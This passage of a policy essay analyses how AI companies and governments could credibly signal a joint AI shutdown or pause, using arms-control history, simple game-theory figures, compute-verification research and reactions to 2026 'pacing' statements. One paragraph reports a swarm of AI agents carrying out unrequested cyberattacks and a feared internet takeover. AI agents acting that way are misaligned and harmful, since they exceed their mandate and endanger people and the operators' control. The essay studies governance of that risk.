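American intelligence also undermined Nixon's signal. In the 1960s the FBI and the Army began feeding the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological weapons, partly through double agents. After Nixon's announcement they also falsely claimed that the United States had kept a secret germ programme, and they continued the deception until mid-1971. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book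 details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that Soviet officials had apparently increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. Yet according to Leitenberg's slides, no available Politburo document mentions the deception, and none of his informants had heard of it. The deception may have deepened Soviet suspicion, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the decision to expand.

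Soviet leaders had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, and reportedly said the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. The general staff feared a war with China as well as with the United States. Zilinskas also lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as a reason for the decision. Leitenberg suggests that some officials saw the end of the American programme as an opportunity to gain an advantage. If so, they believed Nixon and exploited his restraint, and a more convincing signal would not have stopped them.

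Different people in the same government could have held these opposite beliefs. Because outsiders could not inspect the American laboratories, officers who honestly doubted Nixon had no good way to find out they were wrong. Any superiors who knew the truth could use the supposed American threat to keep their scientists working.

Inspection came more than twenty years late, in December 1991, when Alibek toured four American sites with a Soviet delegation. A former weapons plant in Arkansas, where he found a notebook from 1973 on a dusty floor, helped convince him that the Americans had stopped. The military officers remained unconvinced, and one climbed a water tower to check that it was real. His caution was less foolish than it looked, because visits that find nothing can leave considerable doubt. If an officer thought there was an even chance of a secret programme, hidden at one of ten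 equally likely sites, finding nothing at four of them should lower his estimate only to about 38 per cent.

The case also casts doubt on how far trust over one weapon should extend to others. While Gorbachev was destroying missiles under inspection, his government was still developing germ weapons. Leitenberg's slides show that by November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its germ stockpiles because it expected foreign inspectors under a future chemical weapons treaty, but advanced research continued. The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that after a leading scientist defected in 1989 and told Britain about the programme, Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up.

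### From weapons to AI

These are only three cases, and historians know them well because they ended dramatically, so they can't show how often restraint works. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that distrust often leads policy-makers to dismiss cooperative signals even when the two sides have compatible preferences. But a failed offer doesn't prove mistrust. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011) explains that the two superpowers came close to a disarmament treaty in the mid-1950s, and that declassified papers later suggested the United States had not wanted one.

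None of the governments gave up everything that threatened its rival. The table compares what they kept with what an AI operator might keep.

| What the government gave up | What it kept | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere | Its arsenal and underground tests | Halting trials of new models while existing ones run |
| Medium-range missiles | Long-range missiles | Deleting one model for good while others run |
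| 500,000 troops | Larger forces in Europe than NATO's | Switching off some data centres |
| Germ weapons | Defensive laboratories and expertise | Closing a public service but keeping a copy for safety research |

The lesson about visibility probably carries over best to AI. If a company switched off a public AI service, its customers and rivals would notice within minutes, much as other countries could detect a nuclear test in the open air. A copy running inside the company would be harder to judge from outside, like the work of a germ laboratory. Rivals might suspect even an honest operator that kept a copy for safety research, as Soviet officers suspected the American medical unit. An operator could also undermine its own signal, for example if its security staff spread false rumours of a secret model to mislead spies.

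The weapons cases are a less useful guide to the costs of switching off AI. Kennedy lost no income by halting tests, but an AI company would start losing revenue as soon as it switched off its main system. That loss could make its signal more convincing than his, unless it had already planned to retire that system. A shutdown would also be easier to reverse than the destruction of a missile, so a doubtful rival might want to see it last. The Bush administration could take months to study Gorbachev's troop cuts while the Soviet Union remained heavily armed. An AI company that had switched off its only product might not survive that long.

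## Which signals could reveal a wish to switch off AI?

An operator can restart an AI system within minutes of switching it off. Copies of the model may still be running elsewhere or in private, and the users who lose the service bear part of the burden. These facts affect how much a rival should conclude from a shutdown.

### What a rival can learn from a shutdown

The American export-control order that froze Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and how completely it can restore one, although the order had nothing to do with a rival's offer to stop. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other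 models remained available. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

Easy reversal makes a switch-off less credible as a signal, because an exploiting operator can switch off, wait for its rival to follow, and switch back on. But the rival can restart just as fast once it notices. Suppose A and B agree to stop for a year, and A is an exploiting operator that would get 5 over the year from running alone, 3 from a joint stop and 1 if both run. If A restarts at once and B takes a fraction f of the year to notice and restart too, A gets 5f + (1 − f), or 1 + 4f. This is more than 3 only if f is above 1/2. So even an exploiting A would not restart at once if B would respond within six months, unless A could gain something lasting in the meantime. A would still gain by restarting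 near the end of the year, when the time left is less than twice the time B needs to respond.

This calculation assumes that B would notice the restart, which it might not if only A's staff were using the model. The June order separately named Anthropic's foreign employees, a reminder that people inside a company can use a model the public can't. Internal use could even grow after a shutdown. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that an AI company gives half of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers, and that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed. Under these assumptions, a company that closed its public service and gave the freed chips to research on stronger models would speed that research up by about 38 per cent. A rival could reasonably find this more alarming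 than the public service had been.

Closing a public AI service is a weaker signal when the rival cannot tell whether the operator is still using the AI internally. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy A would switch off half the time. B also thinks that an exploiting A would close its public service 40 per cent of the time but keep running the AI in private. Seeing the service close then raises B's estimate that A is trustworthy only to 45 per cent. If B could see that A had really switched off, and thought an exploiting A would do so only 10 per cent of the time, its estimate would rise to 77 per cent.

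Copies make this signal harder to send credibly. A model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that preventing use becomes very challenging once weights reach malicious actors or the public. An operator that has published a model's weights can't send this signal about that model, because other people will go on running it. An operator that has kept them private can delete them, but outsiders can't confirm that no copy survives. Keeping a copy has one advantage for credibility, since a trustworthy but nervous operator will stop more readily if it knows it can recover.

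Harm to users can also make a shutdown either more or less convincing as a signal. After the June shutdown, a reviewer wrote in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a promising software project had stopped because older models were much less accurate at the work. Customers' anger is visible, and an operator can't easily fake it. But angry customers will also press the operator to switch back on, and some will move to the rival, which makes running alone more profitable for the rival. If hospitals or banks depend on the system, a promise to keep it off may be hard to believe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to shut down an AI built into power grids, communications or finance without enormous disruption.

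### Six candidate signals

Sending a useful signal should hurt an exploiting side more than a trustworthy one, and the rival should be able to see the signal. Its usefulness also depends on how easily the sender can reverse it and what the sender loses if the rival keeps its AI running.

The easiest signal to send is a public conditional pledge, such as "If our rival verifiably switches off its main system by 1 March, we will switch ours off the same day." An exploiting operator could make this pledge as easily as a trustworthy one, but it can still help two trustworthy operators that keep their systems running only because each expects the other to. A pledge is more useful if it names the system, the date and the evidence the operator would accept, because the operator then has fewer excuses for not switching off if its rival complies. A promise to stop if everyone else does is less useful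 because its condition may never be met.

An operator could go further and switch off one system for a fixed time, but this sacrifice may be too small to reassure a doubtful rival. Suppose one system accounts for 40 per cent of what A stands to gain from running over a year. Switching it off for a month gives up about 3 per cent of the year's stakes. In the earlier two-round example, a doubtful rival needed a first step of 48 per cent, so even switching the system off for the full year would fall short. A brief switch-off is more useful as a rehearsal, because it lets the rival check whether its monitoring can detect when the system is off.

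In a matched staged shutdown, each side switches off one part of its AI and continues only if the other does the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "off switch" that covers AI in use as well as AI in development. The switch could have several levels, differing in how long the halt lasts or which activities it covers, and a treaty could impose the same duties on every party. Stages limit what a trustworthy operator can lose before it discovers that its rival isn't following. But if both sides begin with systems they were about to retire and leave their best ones until last, an exploiting operator can comply until the final stage while giving up almost nothing.

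Idling the computing hardware would stop internal use as well as public use, because nobody can use chips without power to serve customers, run a private copy or train a successor. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard complete shutdown of a monitored facility as a reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. Inspectors can then confirm that the chips stay off. Barnett and colleagues judge that the technology for inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres is ready, but that controls built into the chips lack even working prototypes.

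Undeclared hardware is the weak point, because it can be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a facility by how many of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would match its computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough to recognise in satellite images. The cooling equipment at a site equivalent to 1,000 H100s looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site equivalent to 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. If a government were actively hiding a site, they could not rule out one equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

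These limits come from work on agreements to stop AI development. They may be more serious for a shutdown of existing AI. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a hidden site too small to train a new leading model could still run an existing one.

An operator could instead let inspectors into facilities that are still running, either to show that it has nothing to hide or to prepare for a later shutdown. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by inspecting only the largest sites and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. If someone has tampered with 5 per cent of the racks, checking just 50 at random gives a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that checks at some data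 centres reveal nothing about others, so a race could continue in secret.

Finally, each side could tell a neutral party in confidence whether it would join a stop, and the neutral party would announce the result only if both said yes. This protects an operator from looking weak if its rival refuses, although an operator that has said yes and hears nothing can infer that its rival said no. An exploiting operator would also say yes, hoping that its rival would then stop, so the announcement can't raise A's estimate of the chance that B is trustworthy. But it can correct a mistaken second-order belief. If A and B each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy, both may still run because each expects the other to run. An announcement would let them stop together, since 60 per cent is above the threshold of one half, but it would not help if their estimates were 40 per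 cent.

A neutral party that did more than pass on answers would itself need to be credible. Kydd (2006) finds that a mediator interested only in promoting cooperation can't build trust in a single round. Harvard Gazette's *Which side are you on?* (2002) reports his explanation that someone who mainly wants to prevent a war will say whatever prevents it, true or not. For the same reason, an organisation that campaigns for AI shutdowns would be a poor judge of whether B could be trusted. A mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can partly overcome this problem.

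| Signal | Cost to an exploiting side | What the rival can see | How easily the sender can reverse it | Sender's risk if the rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conditional pledge | Low, unless breaking it brings a penalty | The promise, but no change in behaviour | Easily, with some embarrassment | Very low |
| Time-limited switch-off of one system | Low if the system is minor or the period short | Loss of the public service, but not internal use | Within minutes | Lost revenue and customers for that period |
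| Matched staged shutdowns | Low at first, higher once major systems are off | Public services at each stage, but internal use only with inspection | Within minutes at any stage | Limited to the current stage |
| Idling chips under inspection | High, because it ends internal use too | Declared sites, but not small hidden ones | Quickly, but not in secret | High, because research and revenue both stop |
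| Opening running facilities to inspectors | High if it has something to hide there | Activity at declared sites | The sender can expel inspectors but can't take back what they learned | Exposure of commercial or military secrets |
| Confidential answer to a neutral party | Very low | Nothing unless both say yes | Easily before an announcement | Very low unless the answer leaks |

Idling chips under inspection is the most informative of the six signals, because it would take away what an exploiting operator most wants to keep. It is also the hardest for a frightened operator to do first. The confidential answer and the precise pledge are better suited to starting the process. Matched stages are better suited to making the risk bearable, provided that they soon reach important systems.

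### Why stopping alone is frightening

An operator that stops alone may fear losing customers, and may also fear that a rival whose AI keeps improving could eventually impose whatever terms it liked. Stopping alone would be less frightening if the rival could convincingly promise not to do this. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make such a promise to its adversaries. Their paper is about how a leading state would use future AI, and does not propose switching it off. They worry that a country might attack first if it expected "trampling", their term for using an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another country's survival.

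Powerful AI makes the promise hard to believe for two reasons. First, the promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when penalties that look large today might seem trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Second, intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because domination becomes more tempting as it comes within reach. They call this the type shift problem. Most models of costly signals, including Kydd's two-round model, assume a player's type stays the same.

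In their own model, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and sends a signal. Its adversary then decides whether to attack. If the adversary waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive United States can't recover what it gave up to look restrained, whatever it does next, so only a penalty for breaking its promise can deter it. That penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination.

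Ordinary political penalties are unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they thought their country had gained from it. Other governments would have less power to retaliate once the United States was dominant. Patell and Guest therefore combine several weaker measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. A more speculative idea is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another jurisdiction. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and note that a dominant country might take the chips back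 by force.

They are more hopeful about reassuring an adversary that is unsure of the danger. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then trample others. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If reassurance lowered the third chance to 30 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 7.5 per cent, which would be low enough to prevent an attack by an adversary that would attack only if the risk were above 10 per cent.

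A joint stop would largely avoid the need for such promises, because neither side would be gaining the advantage the other feared. Timing also matters, because a leader that offers to stop while its lead is small can still face penalties large enough to make its promise believable.

### How long can a pause last?

Gan models how long a leader could pause alone without losing too much of its lead, and how long two rivals could sustain a joint pause. The pause applies to developing stronger AI, while existing models continue to serve customers. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower, which advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion, and it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. If the leader pauses, the follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn from the leader.

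In a simplified version of Gan's model, let G be the initial gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader pauses, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. Under Gan's full set of assumptions, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead, and a longer unilateral pause would let the follower overtake. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Under either estimate, the leader can stop first, but only for a short time before it loses its lead.

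In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. The main benefit of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends once one country has safely reached the most advanced AI in the model. If the other country's development remains dangerous, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

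Each country would still gain by advancing in secret, so Gan adds monitoring. In his main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival starts racing again. Even far from perfect monitoring can therefore deter cheating, provided the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

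Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power and catches up faster. That leaves less time to detect the cheating, so monitoring has to be more frequent, and eventually it costs more than the pause is worth.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
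|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost month 32, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it lasts until about month 25. Agreements between closer rivals don't last as long. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so the two countries could never start an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

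Gan assumes that both countries have prisoner's dilemma preferences, so the purpose of monitoring in his model is to deter exploiting types. Two trustworthy types would not want to cheat, but each would still want monitoring as evidence that its rival was keeping its promise. Gan notes that racing remains a stable outcome even with enough monitoring, so the two might never start cooperating without some reassurance.

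His clock would work differently if existing systems were also off. An operator that cheated could use its finished model at once, but its rival could restart just as quickly. The time the rival took to notice would then matter more than the time the cheater took to catch up. New chips would still make secretly resuming development more dangerous each month, which is a reason for a long shutdown to cover chip deliveries too.

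### Does good verification make trust unnecessary?

If A could always check whether B's AI was off, A might not need to know anything about B's character. Coe and Vaynman (2019) state this objection in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. With enough monitoring, a state would detect cheating immediately and respond, so there would be "no need for trust" and it would not matter whether either side had aggressive aims. They then ask why states so rarely make such agreements.

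They answer that inspection exposes the side that accepts it. In their model, one state can build arms and another can monitor it. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that the first state is complying, but not so much that the second gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access does both. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, even though it had nothing to hide from them, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that his weapons programmes were over, which contributed to the war of 2003.

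Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for a similar reason, fearing that they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of large warships, which governments could count by spying, without admitting inspectors.

So a side that accepts inspection still needs another kind of trust, that its rival won't use the inspectors to harm it. Suppose A values a joint stop at 4 and both sides running AI at 1. Inspectors would let a hostile B do A further damage of L, and A thinks the chance that B would do so is q. A should accept inspection if 4 − qL is more than 1. If the damage is 5, A can accept as long as q is below 60 per cent. If A fears an attack on its data centres that would do damage of 30, q has to be below 10 per cent. Refusal is weak evidence that an operator is cheating, since a frightened operator with nothing to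 hide might also refuse.

Inspections of AI could reveal secrets as well as whether a country is complying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. The same data centre might serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better data analysis would make cheating easier to catch but would also expose more secrets. A worried government might then restrict access, which would raise new doubts and lead the other side to demand more. Daley recommends monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the inspectors collected. He doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work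 against a determined state.

Switching off may be easier to verify by inspection than pacing. To confirm that chips are off, inspectors mainly need to check the power supply and prevent tampering, whereas confirming that a company is training only permitted models requires knowing something about the work its chips are doing. Inspectors would still learn the number and location of the chips, which a government might not want to reveal if its armed forces relied on them.

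Governments must also decide how much doubt they can accept, because technology can't determine that. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist.

Verification can still reduce the trust that a joint stop requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers verification of many AI agreements feasible even at short notice, but says it would need substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection. In a later book, Vaynman finds that periods of political uncertainty can lead states that had expected deception to take calculated risks through intensive verification. Deep mistrust therefore does not rule out inspections, but some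 state still has to accept the risk of letting inspectors in.

### Several audiences and several rivals

An operator that shuts down its AI may have to tell its rival one thing and its customers, investors, voters and other governments something incompatible. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June under an order it thought mistaken, it apologised to customers and promised to restore access as soon as possible. That message was sensible in the circumstances. If an operator said the same after stopping voluntarily, it would reassure its customers but also tell its rival that the stop would be short.

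Some audiences may conclude the opposite of what the sender intended. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show restraint by allowing more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. They warn that adversaries might instead conclude that new AI weapons were coming. Similarly, a rival might take a sudden shutdown as evidence that the operator had found something dangerous, or had built something better and no longer needed the old model.

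A rival may also be unable to tell whether a signal comes from a company or its government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. A Chinese official might likewise take one American company's shutdown for government policy, and then feel deceived when another American company kept its AI running. Signals also reach domestic opponents of an agreement, and Daley expects them to use any remaining uncertainty about compliance to argue that the agreement can't work.

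Trust becomes harder to sustain as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a trustworthy operator will stop only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that all its rivals will stop. If the rivals decide independently, an operator with four rivals needs to be about 84 per cent sure of each. If it has seven rivals and is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all of them will stop is only 48 per cent, so it keeps running. The other trustworthy operators can make the same calculation. One known exploiting rival may be enough to keep all of them running, even if they trust one another completely.

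The damage that one rival can do depends on how far behind it is. Scher and colleagues expect that, without worldwide enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China to halt AI development would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. They propose using that time to bring in other countries by offering security and access to permitted AI, and by imposing economic sanctions if necessary. The leaders would not have this time if a rival already ran an equally powerful system.

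Operators could also avoid giving every rival a veto. In the example with seven rivals, suppose the operator pledged to stop if at least six of them did. The chance of meeting that condition is 85 per cent, compared with 48 per cent if all seven had to stop. This makes sense only if the operator could tolerate one rival keeping its AI on. If a single system could cause the catastrophe or take the whole market, the operators would have to restrain its owner before they could safely rely on each other.

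## How were the restraint signals of 2026 read?

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down. Critics in Washington and Beijing suspected them of seeking an advantage. The statements, and most of the acts that followed, concerned how fast companies develop and release new models, and nobody in this exchange offered to switch off a running AI system. These signals are therefore only indirect evidence about a joint decision to switch AI off.

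### The call to pace the frontier

The campaign began on 28 July, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Signing required little sacrifice, because a company can ask for such tools and still develop AI at full speed.

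On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

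He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

The heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay the day it came out. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that it was published at 10 am Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 pm, and at 7 pm Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk is a rival, but Anthropic also buys much of its data-centre capacity from him, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic,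 OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

Like Hassabis's answer at Davos, any of these endorsements could have come from an exploiting type. In an interview released the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a listing could cost him more than an endorsement, and a company that wanted to outspend its rivals would be reluctant to give up the money. But a company might also delay because it expected a poor price, so the decision is only modest evidence of restraint.

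### Pacing and stopping

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that spending an extra year or two on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Reassurance might help with the first objection, since a pause could become feasible if rivals trusted each other to keep it, but it would do much less about the second. Amodei gave three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China verifiably stopped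 too.

By his own account, Amodei would probably decline a joint halt in development even if he trusted every rival completely. He and a rival who wanted a halt would be in what Oye calls deadlock on that question. He says he wants pacing, so they could still be in an assurance game over that. He might answer differently about systems already in service, but his view that a pause in development is undesirable gives rivals little reason to expect him to offer to switch them off.

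He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals did. That would make Anthropic like the operator in earlier examples that is frightened enough to stop whatever the other side does. The statement is also cheap talk, because nobody outside the company can observe when its leaders have reached that conclusion.

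### American suspicions

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, responded to the essay the night it appeared by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Declining Sacks's dare to slow down alone revealed less about a company than he suggests, because a trustworthy company that doubts its rivals would usually decline too. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that a company is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy company would slow alone 20 per cent of the time and an exploiting one 5 per cent. His estimate should then fall only from 50 to 46 per cent if the company doesn't slow, but rise to 80 per cent if it does.

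Companies also face a legal obstacle, whatever their motives. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That could explain why companies that trusted each other had not agreed to slow down, though it would not stop one of them from slowing down alone.

Other critics looked at who would gain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about the same article, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits a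 leader more than a follower, so an endorsement from a company that was behind would be somewhat stronger evidence of fear.

President Trump rejected the call outright. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel, and said only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. His administration had already clashed with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Trump's hostility may therefore be reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because an opponent made it.

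He had sounded milder the day before. He dismissed the warnings but talked of putting guardrails in place, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted a need for guardrails that Sunday, but two days later he said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A foreign official trying to learn what the American government wanted would have heard several different positions within three days.

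### The reply from Beijing

On 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hinder the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its development together. Scribner describes this as criticism of the calls to slow down. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, treat it as an answer to Amodei's proposals for restraining China. Their reading fits Guo's words better. He rejected confrontation but neither refused nor offered to slow Chinese development.

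State media were harsher. An editorial in the newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) blamed the company's worries about competition. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down. His description of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," almost exactly matches the definition of an exploiting type.

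Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Qi he thought Americans expected other countries to treat the United States as it would treat them. If he is right, Americans fear China because they project their own ambitions onto it, and a Chinese promise of restraint would do little to calm that fear.

These comments are good evidence of what Chinese state media wanted readers to think, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Global Times chose the experts, and a government that privately found Amodei sincere might still have preferred to accuse him in public. Suspicion of Anthropic also predated the essay. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the company's 14 May policy paper, complaining that it urged Washington to slow China down instead of talking to it. A reader who already held that view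 in June would have needed strong evidence to interpret the September essay differently.

### Why one package could look like two

The essay itself gave Chinese readers grounds for their suspicion. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, repeated the chip request the same day. In his November essay, Amodei again proposed coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts three bills on export controls that he supports.

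The two halves are consistent if one accepts Amodei's premise that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. If chip controls cut Chinese progress to three quarters of its normal speed, the lead lasts two years.

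| | American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing without chip controls | 50% | 100% | 12 months |
| Pacing with chip controls | 50% | 75% | 24 months |

Amodei sees the controls as providing a second year for safety work. To a Chinese company, they mean that a foreign government has slowed it by a quarter without its consent, while the foreign companies have promised to slow only by an amount that keeps them in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may be a good way to persuade Americans, but it does little to reassure China, because the sender is saying that it will give up nothing in the contest China cares about.

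Trump and Ma could both object to Amodei without misreading him, because each noticed the half of the package that would hurt his own country. Trump thought a slowdown would please China, and Ma thought the call for one was a way of putting pressure on China.

The American lead may also be too small to allow much slowing. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. That figure doesn't measure the lead in time, but if the lead is short, a slowdown under Amodei's rule would have to be very brief or depend heavily on chip controls.

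### Outsiders with badges

The most concrete result of the essay was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as an example of a suitable group. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Within hours, Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

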